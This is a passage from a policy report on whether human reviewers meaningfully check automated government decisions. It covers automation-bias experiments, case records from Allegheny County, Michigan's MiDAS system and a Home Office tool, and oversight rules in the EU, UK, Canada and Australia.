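Warnings don't always work, however. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. They chose one applicant from each pair for a job or a loan, either alone or with an AI recommendation. One AI system ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen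 also showed how much each characteristic counted, so participants could see when the system marked an applicant down for being a woman.

In an experiment reported by the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, participants followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. The lab concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

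Money probably helps explain why this warning failed when Kupfer's worked. Gaudeul and colleagues paid the professionals according to how well their chosen applicant had done at adding up numbers or how much the applicant had repaid. The discriminatory systems were the better predictors, at about 91 per cent accuracy against 84.5 per cent in the hiring version, so participants could expect to earn more by following them. In interviews afterwards, the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. In Kupfer's experiment, checking served the participants' own goal of finding a good applicant. Telling an official about a fault may do little if correcting it goes against the interests of the official or the agency.

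Explanations of individual outputs have also had mixed results. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe earlier work in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice but no more accurate. They tested a different kind of explanation, a chart of the system's possible ethnic bias. Their 48 lay participants decided parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart. They showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone.

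The better comparison is with the same recommendations without the chart, and against those the chart improved fairness only marginally. The researchers had also balanced the recommendations between groups, which may explain much of the improvement over unaided decisions. They generated the bias figures at random rather than with a working model, so the chart could make participants think about ethnicity but couldn't help them identify which recommendation was wrong.

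An agency can also choose when the reviewer sees the output. Agudo and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and received advice from a supposed AI system before or after giving their own view. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when it came first. Judging first lets a person notice when the advice disagrees with their own answer, which they may never form if they start from the advice. This protection is only partial, since participants in Kahn's experiment always answered before they saw any advice and some still switched to a wrong answer.

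For the invented debt, judging first would have an extra benefit. An official who had to work out the overpayment before seeing the software's $5,850 would need the person's pay for each fortnight, and would discover that the file contained only a yearly total. But officials would then be doing calculations that the agency bought the software partly to avoid. The agency could limit this work by asking for an independent answer on only some files.

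### Time, effort and rare errors

An experiment in diagnostic pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), tested the effect of time pressure. Participants who had to hurry did not follow wrong AI advice more often, but they did worse when they followed it. The researchers measured reliance with the weight of advice, which compares how far people move from their first estimate with how far the advice was from it:

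weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an assessor thinks a person needs 40 hours of care and the software recommends 30. Settling on 38 gives the advice a weight of 0.2, and settling on 32 gives it a weight of 0.8. Participants gave the advice more weight under time pressure, so its errors did more damage. Counting how many people gave in to wrong advice would not have shown this.

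Time pressure also hurt the performance of participants who worked without AI, and the drop was less obvious when they had it. The software may therefore still be worth having in a rushed office, although its mistakes will do more harm there than in a calm one. However, the time for careful review has to come from somewhere else, because the software saved very little. Gosciak's caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, and Colorado's adjudicators saved almost no time.

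The effort a correction takes matters as well as the time available for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. The Australian care software adds such work by asking assessors to justify an override. This requirement can discourage careless overrides, but it will also discourage some good ones. An agency could reduce this effect by also asking for a short reason when the assessor agrees.

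A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, concluded that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. People using a consistently accurate aid have less reason to expect a mistake and less practice at finding one.

Some of this is sensible, because an override needs stronger evidence when errors are rarer. If wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting an output are equally bad, the evidence for an override must be at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one when one output in ten is wrong, and 99 times as likely when one in a hundred is. The harm comes when reviewers stop looking for evidence, because then d′, their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, falls as well.

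Few experiments can reproduce the situation of an official who has approved correct outputs for six months. Participants in the Dutch studies made one decision each, and Gosciak's caseworkers answered 45 questions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves expect deference to grow as officials get used to reliable systems.

### Why the results clash

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the teams made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people don't defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. Gosciak and colleagues found that people do worse with wrong advice than with none. Both can be true, since wrong advice from a respected colleague might have misled the caseworkers just as badly. The second comparison is usually more useful to an agency that has already installed software.

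The experiments also differ in how participants got contrary evidence. The Dutch participants saw it in the next column of a table, and most used it, whereas Gosciak's caseworkers had to remember it, and most lost confidence in what they knew. This contrast is the best experimental support for the view that reviewers need facts that could show the output to be wrong. However, no team has yet tested that view directly by giving two groups the same wrong output and putting the disproving document in only one group's file.

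In the Los Angeles experiment, wrong advice lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, because they answered few of the hard ones correctly without advice. So an agency can't assume that its reviewers will catch even obvious errors.

Stakes and motivation may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where people gain by working fast, and gave them decisions in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no bias used experts on work that matched their own jobs. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check.

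The newer experiments partly contradict this. The caseworkers in Los Angeles and the professionals in Italy and Germany followed bad advice even in their own fields. But the caseworkers knew the particular rules poorly, and the professionals had a financial reason to follow the advice. Experience in a field may therefore protect a reviewer only if it covers the point on which the software is wrong.

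Participants also know that researchers are watching. The Dutch civil servants may have wanted to look fair, and the Colorado adjudicators may have worked harder than usual. Both effects would make officials look better in an experiment than in their normal work, so findings that officials resist wrong advice deserve more caution than findings that they follow it.

### Authority and appeals

In almost all these experiments, participants could reject the software's answer by choosing another, and their answer stood. Nobody had a manager who counted overrides, a contract that depended on following guidance, or a statute that forbade a different result. The closest tests of authority were the experiment in which corrections took extra work and the one in which a fairer choice could cost money. Participants did not reliably resist bad advice in either. The professionals also asked Gaudeul and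 colleagues for better guidance on when to override, which suggests that some people who have the power to override a system are unsure when they may.

The experiments also provide little evidence about appeals. Their participants resemble an official who signs a decision before it goes out. An internal reviewer or tribunal member starts with a finished decision and a person who says it is wrong and may bring new evidence. Agudo's result is a reason for concern here because the reviewer sees the agency's answer first. But the person's complaint may counteract this by pointing to a possible error for the reviewer to check.

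A researcher could test this with old benefit files that contain known errors. Some reviewers would see the agency's figure, and others would calculate the benefit themselves without seeing it. Half of each group would also get a letter from the claimant. If the letter raised the share of errors caught much more than hiding the figure did, agencies would do better to spend money on helping people explain what went wrong than on redesigning reviewers' screens.

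## How often officials depart from deployed systems

Officials who work with a live system have a queue, a manager and a real person waiting for the result, and each decision leaves a record. These records can show whether officials overrode outputs that were wrong, but only if something later identifies the errors. This happened by accident at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, and after a scandal in Michigan, where the state re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings. Both records are about a decade old, but a newer override rate without such a check would tell us less.

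### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its hotline staff a risk score for calls alleging child neglect or abuse. Staff decide whether to "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to the family. For each child, two statistical models estimate the chance that the county will later place the child outside the home and the chance of another call to the hotline. Staff see the highest result as a number from 1 to 20. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the system labels the call a mandatory screen-in, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

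The county later discovered that its live database queries had returned zeros for some of the models' inputs, so staff had seen the wrong score for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the score staff saw with the score the models would have produced from correct data, for calls up to December 2017.

Staff overrode 34 per cent of all the mandatory labels they saw and 43 per cent of those that appeared by mistake, so they must have overridden less than 34 per cent of the correct ones. If one label in five was mistaken, for example, the rate for correct labels was about 32 per cent. On that assumption d′, which measures how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones, was about 0.3. A reviewer who overrides labels at random would score 0. Staff were therefore somewhat more likely to override a wrong label than a correct one, but not by much.

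Staff did better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. When calls that should have carried the mandatory label had a displayed placement score more than 12 points too low, staff screened them in as often as calls that did carry the label.

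Staff do not seem to have noticed the fault itself. They could hear the caller and look up the county's records on the family, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced. The screen showed the score without explaining it. The researchers think a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records. They also credit the time staff had to read those records, though they don't report how long a call took.

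A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the models would have produced with good data, but the models may be wrong about a family even with good data. The study therefore shows that staff can catch data errors, but it doesn't show that they can catch a bad model. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off, so a call with a mistaken label could be one that should have scored 17. Overriding a correct label was not always a mistake, because the county expected staff to weigh factors not included in the score, such as a recent investigation.

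Home visits after the calls give a partial check on staff's decisions. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Staff had picked out families who turned out to need help. But nobody visits a family when staff screen out the call, so the county learns much less about those decisions.

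The data also cover only the first 17 months. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers later missed even obvious errors. Staff who joined the hotline after 2016 never did the job without a score and might override fewer wrong scores.

### Which mistakes people correct

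The hotline staff corrected low scores more readily than high ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises a study in which Maryland judges did the opposite. Human errors had led to miscalculated sentencing recommendations, and judges tended to discount those that were too high but were more likely to go along with those that were too lenient for violent offences.

Hotline staff and judges could both spot errors, but each group let through more errors of one kind. Hotline staff may fear leaving a child in danger more than an unnecessary visit, and judges may fear an excessive sentence more than a light one. An agency that knows which errors its reviewers tend to miss can focus extra checks on those errors.

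Overrides can also be unfair. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. The Allegheny study found no similar pattern. After the county adopted the tool, staff screened in slightly fewer black children and slightly more white children, and among the highest-risk calls the screen-in rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

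*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight that policies ask of them. In Allegheny, staff with good information did correct many errors, which is evidence against the strongest version of that claim. But the claim that people cannot do this reliably still holds, because staff screened in 57 per cent of calls mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with about 45 per cent of calls overall.

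### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against two of the agency's contractors, explains how the system worked.

When an employer's records did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. A claimant who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post received a finding of intentional fraud. So did people who ticked certain answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The software could not judge intent. The agency then demanded the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and if the person didn't pay, it could take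 their tax refund and part of their wages.

Some findings came from a version of Robodebt's income averaging, in which the agency spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice listing wages of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks in 2014. The agency claimed $4,706 in overpaid benefits and a penalty of $18,824. Her case shows how the agency reached its figures, but it doesn't show that the finding was false, because she later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement.

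The state stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and began to re-examine the old ones. According to Michigan Building Trades, a federation of construction unions, reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported this as a 93 per cent error rate, and a member of Congress called for a full review.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the full results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. The reviewers asked whether each person had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had tried to commit fraud.

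| How the agency made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

None of these 62,784 cases had been appealed. Another 4,955 had been, about one in 14 of the total. That rate is far higher than in Robodebt, but appeals alone would still have left some 44,000 unsupported findings in place.

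A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In most cases, according to the Talent Investment Agency, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency re-examined its own findings without outside review, and it may have upheld some false ones against people who never answered its letters.

### Did the investigators help?

The table covers only people who ended up with a fraud finding, not those an investigator cleared, so nobody can calculate an override rate from it. For the same reason, the difference between the two rates doesn't establish that a human investigator cut the errors by about half.

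The figures fit two hypothetical scenarios equally well. In the first, the software was as unreliable for the cases it referred to investigators as for those it decided alone, so 85 of every 100 people referred were wrongly accused. If the investigators upheld the 15 correct accusations and about 12 of the false ones, 44 per cent of their findings would be wrong, but they would have cleared about 73 of the 85 wrongly accused people, or 86 per cent. In the second, the software referred cases with better evidence, where only 44 per cent of the accusations were wrong to begin with, and the investigators cleared nobody.

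The evidence about how staff worked points towards the less flattering history, at least for one kind of error. The court found that staff could make fraud determinations using the same "logic trees" as the software. These agency rules required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to return the questionnaire, so an official who followed them would agree with the software however carefully he read the file.

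The reasons for the reversals support this too. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 of the staff-involved findings and overturned 6,872. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down these reversals.

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged a quarter's wages | 72% |
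| The agency reached the claimant and got new information | 15% |
| Information arrived after the decision and sat on file | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeal body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaging alone, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed, accounts for about 4,950 reversals, a third of all the staff-involved findings re-examined by then. Staff had no reason to override an averaged figure while the agency treated it as proof, so they let these errors through, as internal review did with Robodebt's errors.

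The agency reversed an averaged finding unless the employer supplied wages week by week, and employers often did not cooperate. The 72 per cent therefore counts findings that the agency couldn't prove, and may include people who did work in the weeks they claimed for. Proof is the right test for an accusation of fraud, but the figure is not a count of innocent people.

In 15 per cent of the other reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. That contact was supposed to have happened already, since the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) described the group as cases with both staff involvement and contact with the claimant.

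"Staff involvement" could mean very little. The system labeled each step with the name of the person who took it, or with "batch" if the software did. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an employee opened the files, and the software then moved them from "pending adjudication" to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the determinations.

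In Michelle Davison's case, by contrast, staff names appear beside every step but one. Employees sent the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and did not resend it after she gave them a new address. The agency issued a fraud finding without hearing her side, and Davison won a late appeal in 2017.

### A British tool that makes agreement easier

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to identify migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Training materials mention deportation, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of these materials after a year of freedom of information requests.

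According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), officials must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, so they have more time to correct a decision that wrongly spares someone from enforcement than one that wrongly approves enforcement.

The Home Office says staff can accept or reject any recommendation and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects", according to a ruling by the ICO, Britain's information regulator. The tool applies business rules and does not learn from data, and managers can narrow its lists to suit their priorities.

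Both accounts can be true. A department may set no target for rejections and still expect staff to clear a certain number of cases, and Privacy International refers to punishing targets and backlogs. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day at six minutes each, and rejecting one takes four minutes longer because the official must explain why. Rejecting ten would take an extra 40 minutes, enough time for nearly seven cases, and the official would notice this even if no manager mentioned it.

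The resulting records would also be lopsided, because a lawyer can read why an official rejected a recommendation but may find no reasons for an acceptance. In a complaint to the regulator, Privacy International quoted representatives of affected migrants who had seen officials accept recommendations without giving reasons.

Even a conscientious official may be unable to find an error when the record itself is wrong, because checking the recommendation against the record will confirm the mistake. In Allegheny, the error arose in producing the score from the records, so staff who opened the records found the correct information. But Privacy International says that Home Office records have given thousands of people the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Only the migrant could correct such a record, and Privacy International says that migrants are not told that the tool is involved.

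The official also sees only the cases that the rules select. If someone should be next in line for a favourable decision but their record does not match the rule, there is no recommendation for the official to reject.

### Where to put the extra step

Allegheny also made disagreement harder by requiring a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label. Staff still overrode these labels a third of the time. Requiring approval therefore doesn't make review a rubber stamp, provided that staff have evidence to show the supervisor and the supervisor is willing to agree.

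It matters more which decision an approval step makes harder. Requiring approval for a decision demands stronger evidence for it, so the requirement should apply to the decision that would do more harm if wrong. At a child welfare hotline, ignoring a child in danger is arguably worse than making an unnecessary visit, although the visit can frighten a family. On that view, it makes sense to require approval before staff drop a high-scoring call.

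CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the Michigan agency to have the software recommend decisions for an examiner to review. This would have been better than what the agency did, but an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because it seemed too punitive. Because the penalty could reach four times the debt, managers should have had to approve accusations rather than decisions to drop them.

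By the same reasoning, the Home Office would ask for an explanation before an official accepts a recommendation to deport someone. It might instead ask for one before an official rejects a recommendation to grant someone status, so a single rule can't be right for both kinds of recommendation.

### When few overrides are good news

Officials who rarely override a tool may be failing to check it, or the tool may be right. The second explanation is especially plausible for software that applies a clear formula to reliable data. An official who recalculates a pension increase and gets the same answer every time has no reason to change it. A high override rate doesn't prove that a tool is bad either, since Allegheny's staff overrode many labels for reasons that the score was never meant to cover.

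Low departure rates can also hide corrections. An official who notices a wrong date of birth and fixes it before running the program has caught an error, but the log will show agreement. Australian aged care assessors can't change the calculated level but can correct an answer, and that correction wouldn't count as a departure either.

The available records differ in how far they can separate these explanations.

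| | Allegheny hotline | Michigan fraud findings | Home Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence beyond the output | The call and the county's records | The claimant's answers, if any, and the employer's wage reports | The person's immigration record, which may itself be wrong |
| Time for each case | Not reported | Not reported, though software closed some staff-opened files in seconds | Not reported |
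| What disagreement requires | A supervisor's approval, for the highest placement scores | A result that the agency's own rules did not allow | An explanation |
| Later check on who was right | A visit, for investigated calls only | Re-examination about two to four years later | None reported |
| Do overrides fall on wrong outputs? | Yes, modestly, for scores that the fault distorted | Unknown, because nobody counted the people whom staff cleared | Unknown |

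Michigan also shows why agreement between staff and software is weak evidence that either is correct. Staff who apply the same rule as the program will agree with it whether or not the rule is sound, and an auditor who asks them to recheck a sample will get the same answer. The auditor needs someone who can question the rule, as the Department of Labor eventually did with averaging.

Michigan's reforms would make a low override rate easier to trust. Since August 2015, trained staff have decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information. Under the settlement described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), employers' wage records must also let the agency tie earnings to a particular week. The agency also agreed to send fraud findings by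 post as well as email, and to delay collection while an appeal is pending. The weekly wage records probably matter most, because staff can use them to check whether a person worked in the weeks they claimed for, which they cannot do with a quarterly total.

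## Rules that define meaningful human involvement

Michigan now has trained staff decide every fraud case, but a rule like that leaves open how much an official must do before the decision counts as theirs. The same question arises under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in some similarly serious way. If any human involvement meant that a decision was not "solely" automated, an agency could avoid the article by having someone click "approve".

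### Article 22 and the token official

In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. An official who must adopt the software's output, or who never opens the file, therefore does not provide meaningful oversight.

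The guidelines are less clear about facts that nobody has collected. If "relevant data" means what the agency already has, an official could read all of it, meet the standard and still confirm the invented debt of $5,850. If it means all data that bears on the case, the official would have to ask for payslips.

Article 22 also gives people only limited protection against governments. It allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person consents, or when legislation authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Where legislation authorises the decision, as it usually would for a benefits agency, the article requires only that the legislation contain "suitable measures" to protect people. National law then largely determines whether a claimant can insist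 on a human reviewer.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid. A German credit agency had scored a loan applicant and argued that the bank made the actual decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned private lending, but the reasoning seems to apply to a caseworker who nearly always adopts a risk score. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the same court held in 2025 that an organisation can't satisfy the right to an explanation by handing over a complex description of its algorithm.

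### Britain's new test

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026. Under the new rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the replacement of Article 22 as a change from a general prohibition to a framework of safeguards.

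The organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These duties apply even when legislation authorises the automation, so a British claimant may have a clearer right than one elsewhere in Europe. The old ban on decisions made by software alone survives mainly for sensitive information such as health records. Such decisions are allowed only with the person's explicit consent, or where they meet a test of substantial public interest and are either necessary for a contract or have a basis in law. Whether an official was meaningfully involved therefore matters more for a disability benefit, which depends on health data, than for a parking fine.

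The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics) produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations describing cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, provided both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to rule out review by officials who have no access to the evidence, or to declare a brief glance sufficient.

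Elsewhere the Act sets two other standards. A police force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement". The ordinary safeguard provides only for "human intervention". A court might well read the two phrases in the same way, though the text doesn't require it to. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if nobody has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have rejected it, even if that officer never rejects any.

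The ICO, the British information regulator, opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. It must also prepare a statutory code on artificial intelligence (AI) and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected later in the year. Until the regulator or the courts say more, agencies have to judge for themselves whether their officials are meaningfully involved in a decision.

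### The AI Act's demands on the overseer

The EU's AI Act addresses human oversight through the design of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who may receive or keep essential benefits and who must repay them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026, suppliers must build these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. The article covers systems that only recommend a decision, and it explicitly mentions automation bias.

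The Act requires little about automation bias, however. The supplier must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency. A line of text on a screen or an hour of training could do that, and the experiments on warnings gave mixed results. The Act requires more for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments may drop this requirement for policing, migration and border control, where a false match can do the most harm.

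The agency using a system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. A caseworker could argue that "support" includes a manageable caseload, but the article does not mention caseloads.

None of this binds benefits agencies yet. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists August 2028 as the date for the rules on AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards that tell suppliers how to comply were not ready. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

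The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Income averaging is probably that kind of software, so an EU country could run a copy of Robodebt without Article 14 applying.

### A definition based on results

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) covers rule-based software as well as AI, and defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions". The other rules describe what the reviewer must have or be able to do, whereas this definition depends partly on whether the decisions improve. An official who overrides outputs at random would not meet it, even with full authority and access to the whole file.

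The paper lists assumptions that rule-makers get wrong, including that the person in charge has the power to decide. When Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The paper also recommends that software recognise cases it can't handle and pass them to a person, leaving enough time to respond. One example is a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and what a claimant has declared. Under this approach, an official would have looked into each Robodebt mismatch before the department sent a letter. The paper is advice, though, and expressly offers no legal interpretation.

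### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal agencies and covers software that assists or replaces officials. Agencies score each system for its likely impact. In the 2021 version, high-impact systems needed human intervention during the process, and a human had to make the final decision. Staff also needed training in how the system worked. The directive requires agencies to test and monitor the software, but it doesn't require equivalent testing of the person who makes the final decision.

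Australia has no general statute on the subject. Agencies preparing new legislation can consult the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills. If software is to make a decision itself, the legislation must say so and should name, by position, the person ultimately responsible, usually a minister or the head of a department. A court then knows whom to hold responsible, but a departmental secretary who is legally responsible for 200,000 decisions will not have read them.

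The guidance is more useful on what software should decide. It warns that Senate committees will look at whether a bill automates decisions requiring judgement, such as whether someone made reasonable efforts. Agencies should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating such decisions. The guidance also tells agencies to consider whether a person can seek merits review when an official replaces the computer's decision with a new one.

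Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would go much further. The Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill grew out of her policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), which covers any decision that software makes or "materially influences". For high-risk decisions, such as cancelling a benefit payment, an official would have to check the result and could change it. The paper also proposes letting an external reviewer remake the decision by hand, which would overcome the limit on tribunals where the statute binds them to a formula.

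The bill may not go as far on that last point. The parliamentary tracking site OPAX has a machine-written summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which mentions preserving existing avenues of review but no new power for tribunals. According to the summary, the bill would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them.

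According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own framework. Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that in July the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge. The best guide to the framework's contents is *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, the Attorney-General's Department's summary of its public consultation. Respondents wanted few exemptions and clear ways for people to intervene at several stages, including by replacing a wrong decision with a correct one. The summary doesn't commit the government to any of this.

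Parliament has been legislating for automation one programme at a time. In June 2026 the University of Technology Sydney objected that the disability insurance bill allowed automation beyond simple, non-discretionary decisions and reduced protections that apply when a human decides (UTS, 2026). A single framework would have given Parliament a standard for assessing that bill.

### What the rules ask for

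| Rule | Who must be able to change the result | What the reviewer must be shown | Time or workload | Must anyone measure how accurate the review is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Someone with authority and competence | All the relevant data | Not mentioned | No |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Not stated, though ministers may define it | Not stated | Not mentioned | No |
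| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The person assigned to oversight | The system's limits and how to read its output | Only "necessary support" | No |
| EDPS paper (advice) | An operator able to intervene | Confidence scores and the reasons for an output | Enough time to react | Not as a duty, but its definition depends on better decisions |
| Canada's directive, 2021 | A human, for high-impact systems | How the system works | Not mentioned | No, only the software |
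| OPC guidance | A named office-holder is responsible, but need not see the case | Not stated | Not mentioned | No |
| Chaney's proposal | An official, for high-risk decisions | Not stated | Quick reviews for applicants, nothing on caseloads | Only the software, with independent oversight |

Most of the rules deal with the reviewer's authority, if only by requiring that a human decide. They are weaker on information, and several call for the reviewer to learn about the software instead of the person. A reviewer who understands exactly how income averaging works but doesn't know when the claimant was employed can suspect that a debt is wrong without being able to show it.

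The omission of workload from these rules may be deliberate, because requiring more time per case means paying for more staff. If officials spent ten minutes on each of 200,000 care assessments a year, the work would take about 33,000 hours, or some 20 full-time staff, which a large department could afford. Ten minutes on each of Robodebt's 794,000 debts would have taken about 80 staff-years. But a useful check meant getting records from an employer, and at two hours a case that would have taken over 900 staff-years. A government that saw the higher figure in a bill's costings might have abandoned the scheme, so there's a case for requiring agencies to publish such estimates.

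### When software advises and an official signs

The British rules leave a gap where automated advice is most common. As Huq points out, the Article 22C safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the result. If a British agency's software produces the invented debt and sends the demand unaided, the person has the right to be told, to reply, to obtain human intervention and to contest the demand. If an official reads the file, finds that the arithmetic is right and signs, the agency can say that a human was meaningfully involved, and the person loses those rights even though the debt is just as wrong.

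The person can still use the ordinary routes, such as reconsideration and an appeal to the tribunal, and may be able to argue that the official failed to inquire into the software's reliability. But these routes are easier to use if the person knows that software produced the figure, and the rights the person has lost include the right to information about an automated decision.

The agency is also the first to judge whether its decisions are solely automated, and organisations are not good at this. According to the legal publisher Chambers, ICO interviews with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 found that many were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions without realising it. These were private hiring decisions, so they are not direct evidence about benefits offices, but the same test applies. A campaign group's article in Computer Weekly, *Everything, everywhere,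 all at once*, accuses British public bodies of avoiding the rules by pointing to human input. The source is partisan, but the law does give agencies a reason to do this. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*.

To close the gap, the EDPS proposes that agencies presume a decision is automated when officials rely heavily on a system's advice, and organise their oversight accordingly. Canada's directive and Chaney's paper cover advisory software from the start. Either approach would be better than the British line, because a claimant's rights would no longer depend on how carefully an official had reviewed the system's output. But software influences almost every modern government decision in some way, and a duty to explain all of it would make the important explanations hard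 to find. Chaney would therefore reserve the strongest requirements for high-risk uses.

### Green's case against oversight rules

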